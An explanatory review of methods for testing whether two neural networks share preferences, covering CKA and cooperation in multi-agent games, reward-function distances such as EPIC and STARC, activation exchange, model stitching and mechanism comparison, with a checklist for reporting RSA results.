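Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, looked for a link between language models' internal similarity and their behaviour. They compared 23 models from eight families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, in 276 pairs that included each model paired with itself. For each pair, they computed linear CKA between activations on 1,000 passages of encyclopaedia text and averaged it over all pairs of layers. The scores ran from 0.11, for two Gemma models of different sizes, to 0.92, for phi-4 paired with itself. A model paired with itself can score below 1 because the average includes comparisons between early and late layers.

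The models then played four games that reward cooperation. In one, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner tried to guess the target word. In another, each model had money it could keep or put into a shared pot, which grew by 30 percent before being split equally. In the third, each demanded part of a dollar, and neither got anything if the demands added up to more than a dollar. In the last, both tried to guess two-thirds of the average of their guesses.

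Some models are better at these games than others, whoever their partner is. To separate this from the effect of similarity, the researchers fitted the model

$$Y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{CKA}_{ij} + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where *Y*ᵢⱼ is the result when models *i* and *j* play, *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are adjustments for each model, and ε is random error. The coefficient β was positive in all four games. An increase in CKA from 0 to 1 would raise correct guesses by 88 percent, earnings from the shared pot by 35 percent, earnings from dividing the dollar by 30 percent, and scores in the number game by 4.5 percent. Over the range of CKA actually observed, the increase in correct guesses was 66 percent.

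The same pairs also did four writing tasks, in which the two models shared ideas before each wrote a response. Pairs of more similar models produced fewer distinct responses. The effect was largest for haiku, where the same increase in CKA reduced the number of distinct poems in a set of ten by about 3.4. Similarity had no significant effect on quality.

Some other factor, such as similar training, might give models from the same family similar activations and also make them cooperate well. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, controlling for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, split text into tokens the same way, or differed in size. In the table, every predictor runs from 0 to 1 and the outcomes are in standard deviations.

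| Outcome | Coefficient of CKA | *p*-value | Other factors with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.060 | 0.001 | Identical models, same family, size difference |
| Number of distinct responses | −0.087 | 0.026 | None |
| Overlap with what a model writes alone | 0.049 | below 0.001 | Same family |

Shared family explains only part of the link with cooperation, since CKA was still significant and had the largest coefficient. The coefficients are small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation between the least and most similar pairs. They may understate the effect, because the analysis seems to pool games with very different scores, which would make the standard deviation larger.

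Family is also a crude measure of what two models share. Models from different companies may have learned from many of the same web pages, but the controls would treat them as unrelated. Potter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure overlap in training data directly, and suggest using representational similarity as an indicator of it. The study is observational, so it can't show that making two models more similar would make them cooperate better.

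The link with cooperation was strongest for CKA in the first third of the layers. The researchers take this as a sign that a shared grasp of words and basic meanings is important. This makes sense for a guessing game, but sharing meanings is different from sharing preferences. Two models with the same preferences can be bad partners. If both demand 70 cents of the dollar, neither gets anything, whereas a model that demands 70 cents does well with one that accepts 30.

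## Which further tests show whether two networks share a preference?

Other tests can show which outcomes a network prefers or whether the measured activations affect its choices, which an RSA score does not show. The simplest test requires no access to activations.

### Comparing choices and rewards

The most direct test is to correlate the two networks' utilities for the same outcomes. Unlike RSA, this shows whether one network's preferences are the reverse of the other's. A rank correlation works well because a few extreme utilities can't dominate it. Computing it within each category of outcomes is also useful, since agreement on broad categories can hide disagreement inside them.

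Comparing only the networks' favourite outcomes is not enough. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

Gleave and his co-authors compare reward functions, which give a number *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in state *s*′. Two different reward functions can favour the same behaviour. Suppose one rewards a robot for reaching a door, and a second also adds reward for each step towards the door and subtracts the same amount for each step away. These additions and subtractions come to the same total over any route to the door, so the best route stays the same. This is an example of potential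 shaping, which adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to each reward, where Φ gives every state a number and γ, the discount factor, determines how much later rewards count.

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, first removes any shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The researcher draws the states *S* and *S*′ and the action *A* independently from distributions chosen in advance. The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen distribution of transitions, and turn it into a distance:

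$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

EPIC ignores reward shaping, any constant added to every reward, and multiplication by a positive number. It does distinguish a reward function from its negative, so the distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

For a reward model that scores single responses, there are no later steps, so γ can be zero. The adjustment then only subtracts each prompt's average reward, but this can reverse the result. Suppose one reward model gives 1 and 2 to two responses to a hard question, and 11 and 12 to two responses to an easy one. A second model gives the same responses 2 and 1, and 12 and 11. The raw rewards correlate at 0.98, even though the models rank both pairs in opposite orders. After the subtraction, the correlation is −1 and the EPIC distance is 1.

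If applied strictly, EPIC would average over responses chosen regardless of the prompt, including answers to other questions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where they are inaccurate. Averaging only over plausible responses to each prompt would reduce this problem.

A small EPIC distance also limits how much an agent loses, judged by the first reward function, if it acts optimally for the second:

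$$\text{loss} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}.$$

The constant *K* must be large enough to cover transitions that the agent encounters more often than the researcher sampled them. If an agent always seeks out one outcome that makes up a ten-thousandth of the sample, *K* is at least 10,000. The bound is therefore weak for an agent that searches for extreme outcomes.

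Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that this bound covers only optimal behaviour. They show that EPIC gives no bound on the worst-case loss across all pairs of policies (rules for choosing actions). Their family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), gives both an upper and a lower bound on this loss. STARC also ignores differences that average out over chance events. For example, a reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails on a fair coin is equivalent to a reward of 5 either way. This requires the probabilities of each action's outcomes, which may be unknown. Because these probabilities vary between environments, two reward functions can match in one environment but not in another.

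*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) interprets a STARC distance near 0 as almost the same ordering of policies, near 1 as almost the opposite ordering, and near 0.5 as unrelated orderings. The 0.5 seems to be a slip. STARC distance is half the distance between two unit vectors, and perpendicular unit vectors are √2 apart, which gives 0.71, as with EPIC.

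### Items that separate preference from content

Two networks may agree about outcomes because they share a preference or because they both respond to the topic. A researcher can separate these explanations by using pairs of items that match in topic and length but differ in desirability.

Gilg and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 500 harmful tasks as a harmless task on the same topic. They gave Gemma-3-27B each task with a response that carried it out, and scored the activations with the preference direction fitted to the default assistant. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than their harmless versions on average, but 1.15 higher when the prompt described an evil character.

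As a control, the researchers fitted a direction to the same utilities in a text encoder, a network that represents what a text is about. Its difference was −3.23 for the assistant and −1.01 for the evil character, so the sign didn't change. But the −3.23 also shows that matching topics leaves much of the content unmatched, because an encoder can also detect harmfulness. A safer test keeps the item the same and changes the preference. When Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese", the direction's predictions for the relevant tasks correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in Gemma's choices.

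Matched pairs can also make RSA more sensitive to preferences. The researcher subtracts each pair's average activation from both of its members, which removes most of what the two have in common. In the earlier example with 90 percent topic variance and 10 percent preference variance, networks that shared only the preference scored 0.012. If the subtraction removes 95 percent of the topic variance and leaves the preference variance unchanged, the expected score rises to 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.045²), or 0.83. When calibrating this score, the researcher should shuffle whole pairs.

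A high score would still not show which member of each pair a network prefers. The score could also be high because the rewriting model wrote all the harmless versions in the same style and both networks represent that style.

### Transferring a preference direction

If two networks represent preference the same way, a direction fitted in one should work in the other once a map connects their activations. The test has five steps.

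1. Fit utilities to both networks' choices, and fit a preference direction **w** to the first network's utilities.
2. Record both networks' activations on a separate set of ordinary texts, and fit a linear map *M* that predicts the first network's activations from the second's.
3. For new outcomes, take the second network's activations **y** and compute **w** · *M***y**.
4. Correlate these predictions with the second network's utilities, and check whether they do better than the first network's utilities do.
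5. Repeat the transfer with a control direction that predicts topic, such as whether an outcome concerns medicine.

Gilg and colleagues made the comparison in step 4 between personas of one network, so they needed no map. With separate networks, the control in step 5 helps explain a failed transfer. If the topic direction transfers but the preference direction doesn't, the map works at least for topics, and the networks may represent preference differently. If neither transfers, the map is probably too poor for the test to be informative.

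A successful transfer can mislead because **w** · *M***y** equals (*M*ᵀ**w**) · **y**, which is just another linear readout of the second network. If the researcher fits the map *M* on the test outcomes, this readout can reproduce the first network's utilities from topic information. The transfer would then show only that the second network contains enough information to predict them.

If each network has a direction for "good by its own standards", the map that best matches their activations on outcomes they disagree about may reverse this direction, because one network likes the outcomes that the other dislikes. Fitting the map on ordinary texts makes a reversal less likely, but these texts may vary so little in desirability that the map is inaccurate along **w**. The researcher should therefore check how well the map predicts positions along **w** on new texts, as well as how well it predicts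 activations overall.

An experiment with image classifiers shows that a fitted map can reveal when one network lacks a single feature that another has. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, trained two networks to identify birds in photographs, some of which had a pink square added. For one network, the square appeared on 70 percent of the pictures of a single species, so it was a useful clue. For the other, it appeared on half of the pictures of every species. When the researchers predicted the first network's pink-square feature from the second network's activations, the correlation was about zero. Two other features transferred well, which ruled out a general failure of the map. The researchers also predicted each network's features from its own activations to estimate the best result such a map could achieve.

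### Exchanging activations between networks

None of these comparisons shows that the activations cause the choices. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) tests whether they do by moving information from one network to another and observing what the second network does.

Model Alignment Search (MAS) learns a rotation for each network that gathers the information behind its behaviour into a few coordinates. It then replaces those coordinates in a target network with the ones from a source network:

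$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = Q_t^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_t\mathbf{h}_t + D\,Q_s\mathbf{h}_s\big).$$

Here **h**ₜ and **h**ₛ are the activations of the target and source, *Q*ₜ and *Q*ₛ are their rotations (with an adjustment for scale), and *D* selects the coordinates to exchange. The target continues from **h**_new, and the score measures how accurately its behavior then matches what the transferred information implies. Grant reports the lowest score across the directions of transfer. The training also exchanges activations within each network, which encourages the rotations to separate the information a network uses from the rest.

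Grant compared MAS with RSA on small networks that read a series of symbols and had to produce the same number of responses. Two recurrent networks, which update a running state with each symbol, differed only in their random starting weights. MAS transferred behaviour well between the two networks at both the input and hidden layers, but the RSA score was low for the input layers. The low score came partly from the use of ranks, since Pearson's correlation on the same distances was close to its maximum.

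RSA and CKA may have erred in the other direction when Grant compared a recurrent network with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Grant considers their hidden-layer scores potentially too high, while the MAS score was low. Earlier work had found that the transformer recomputes the count at every step instead of storing it, so replacing its hidden state doesn't have the same effect as replacing the recurrent network's. The RSA scores may still be correct, because the networks could arrange the inputs similarly but use the results differently.

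In the experiment closest to testing preferences, Grant trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model further on either toxic or non-toxic text. The toxic text included responses that people had liked less when comparing pairs. Information transferred better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one, but transfer between two non-toxic models was not significantly better than in mixed pairs. The result is only indirect evidence about what the models prefer, because they all came from the same original and the score measured how well one predicted the other's next words.

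A researcher could test preferences themselves by taking the relevant coordinates from one network as it reads about a malaria cure and inserting them into another as it reads about a yacht. If the second network then chose the yacht, the two would probably represent "I prefer this" in interchangeable ways. They could still prefer opposite things, so the researcher would also have to compare their utilities. Grant acknowledges that MAS can't guarantee that an exchange leaves out all irrelevant activity.

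### Joining two networks together

Model stitching, the direct test of function mentioned earlier, joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of a second through a small connecting layer, usually linear. The researcher trains only this layer. If the combination performs as well as the second network alone, researchers have often concluded that the two networks represent similar information.

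Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that stitching can succeed even when two networks represent different information. They stitched a network trained only on patches of colour into one trained on greyscale digits. The digit network was 99 percent accurate on its own task, and the combined network classified colours with 100 percent accuracy, although its inputs contained no digits. Stitching still worked when they replaced the first network with random vectors grouped into ten clusters, because the stitch only has to map each cluster to a region that the second network already treats as one of its ten classes.

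If the stitch connects the last hidden layer of one reward model to the readout of another, the combined model can compute any linear readout of the first model's activations. Two reward models with the same activations but opposite preferences would therefore stitch together perfectly, and the test would miss the difference.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network as a control, to estimate how much the stitch learns by itself. MAS is also a stricter test than stitching. In Grant's counting task, MAS needed four dimensions to transfer behaviour well, while a stitch worked almost perfectly with only two. This is partly because a stitch can use information that the first network contains but doesn't use itself.

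*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* changes the data used to train the stitch. The researchers generate images that look different from the originals but that the first network represents almost identically. They train the stitch to reproduce the second network's responses to these images, then test it on ordinary ones. If the second network relies on features that the first does not represent, it will respond differently to the generated and ordinary images, and the stitch will reproduce its responses to the ordinary ones poorly.

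In one comparison, the first network had learned to classify images by the colour of an added pixel, and the second had been trained on normal images. Ordinary stitching showed high similarity between them in the deeper layers, but with the modified method their agreement soon fell to chance. Agreement also fell, though less sharply, between networks that differed only in their random start, so a low score should be judged against the scores of such pairs. The method has been demonstrated only on image classifiers, and the paper acknowledges that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check it against.

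### Comparing concepts and mechanisms

Two networks that make the same choices for different reasons may disagree on new items. Looking for the concepts each network uses can reveal such a difference. Kondapaneni and colleagues break a network's activations for a class of images into ten concepts and interpret each by looking at the images where it is strongest. In one case, a network had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. Predictions of that concept from a second network's activations were too high for pictures of weights and too low for pictures of people lifting them.

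To test whether such differences matter, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced one concept's values in one network with values predicted from the other. Poor predictions changed the first network's outputs when the concept was important to its decisions, but had little effect otherwise. The same approach could show whether a reward model that tracks polish lacks a concept of accuracy that another model relies on. The researchers tested only vision models, and the results depend on how accurately the ten concepts reconstruct the activations.

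Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare mechanisms without having to describe them. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour under study, then check whether a network's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks work in the same way, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time. Their congruity score is 1 in that case, and 0 if the network's own variant is always closer.

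One test of congruity used six hand-written methods for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Each method had 100 network variants. Congruity was high between networks that used the same method. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods, although all the networks were at least 96 percent accurate.

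Sun and Toneva then compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models do this with different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These tests are encouraging, but making the variants requires knowing which components matter, and no one knows this for a language model's preferences over a wide range of outcomes.

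Two networks can also share a mechanism without sharing a preference. For example, both could estimate the value of each option and pick the higher one, but value the options differently.

### Combining the tests

Once a researcher has compared both the calibrated geometry and the choices, the table shows which explanations are likely and how to tell them apart.

| | Geometry alike | Geometry not alike |
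|---|---|---|
| Choices alike | The networks share a preference, or they share topics and happen to agree on these outcomes. Compare choices on matched pairs and in new contexts, then exchange activations. | The networks represent the same preference with different scaling or extra features, or they choose for different reasons. Transfer the preference direction, then test outcomes on which the suspected reasons conflict. |
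| Choices not alike | The networks share a way of representing preference but like different things, or they share only other features. Check whether the transferred direction predicts the second network's utilities better than the first network's utilities do. | The networks differ in both respects, or noise, a poor choice of layer or mismatched contexts hide what they share. Check the noise ceiling and repeat the choices, then compare two training runs of the same network. |

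A published RSA comparison should report at least the following:

- Items: their number, how the researcher chose them, and how much the score varies between subsets.
- Layer: which layer and token position the activations come from, and whether the researcher chose them before seeing the scores.
- Distance: the distance and correlation used, with any rescaling or removal of extreme activations.
- Chance baseline: the scores after shuffling, including any search over layers.
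- Noise ceiling: the reliability of each dissimilarity matrix across different wordings of the same outcomes.
- Untrained control: the score between randomly initialised copies of both networks on the same items.
- Same-recipe control: the score between two training runs that differ only in their random seed, and whether both runs start from the same base model.
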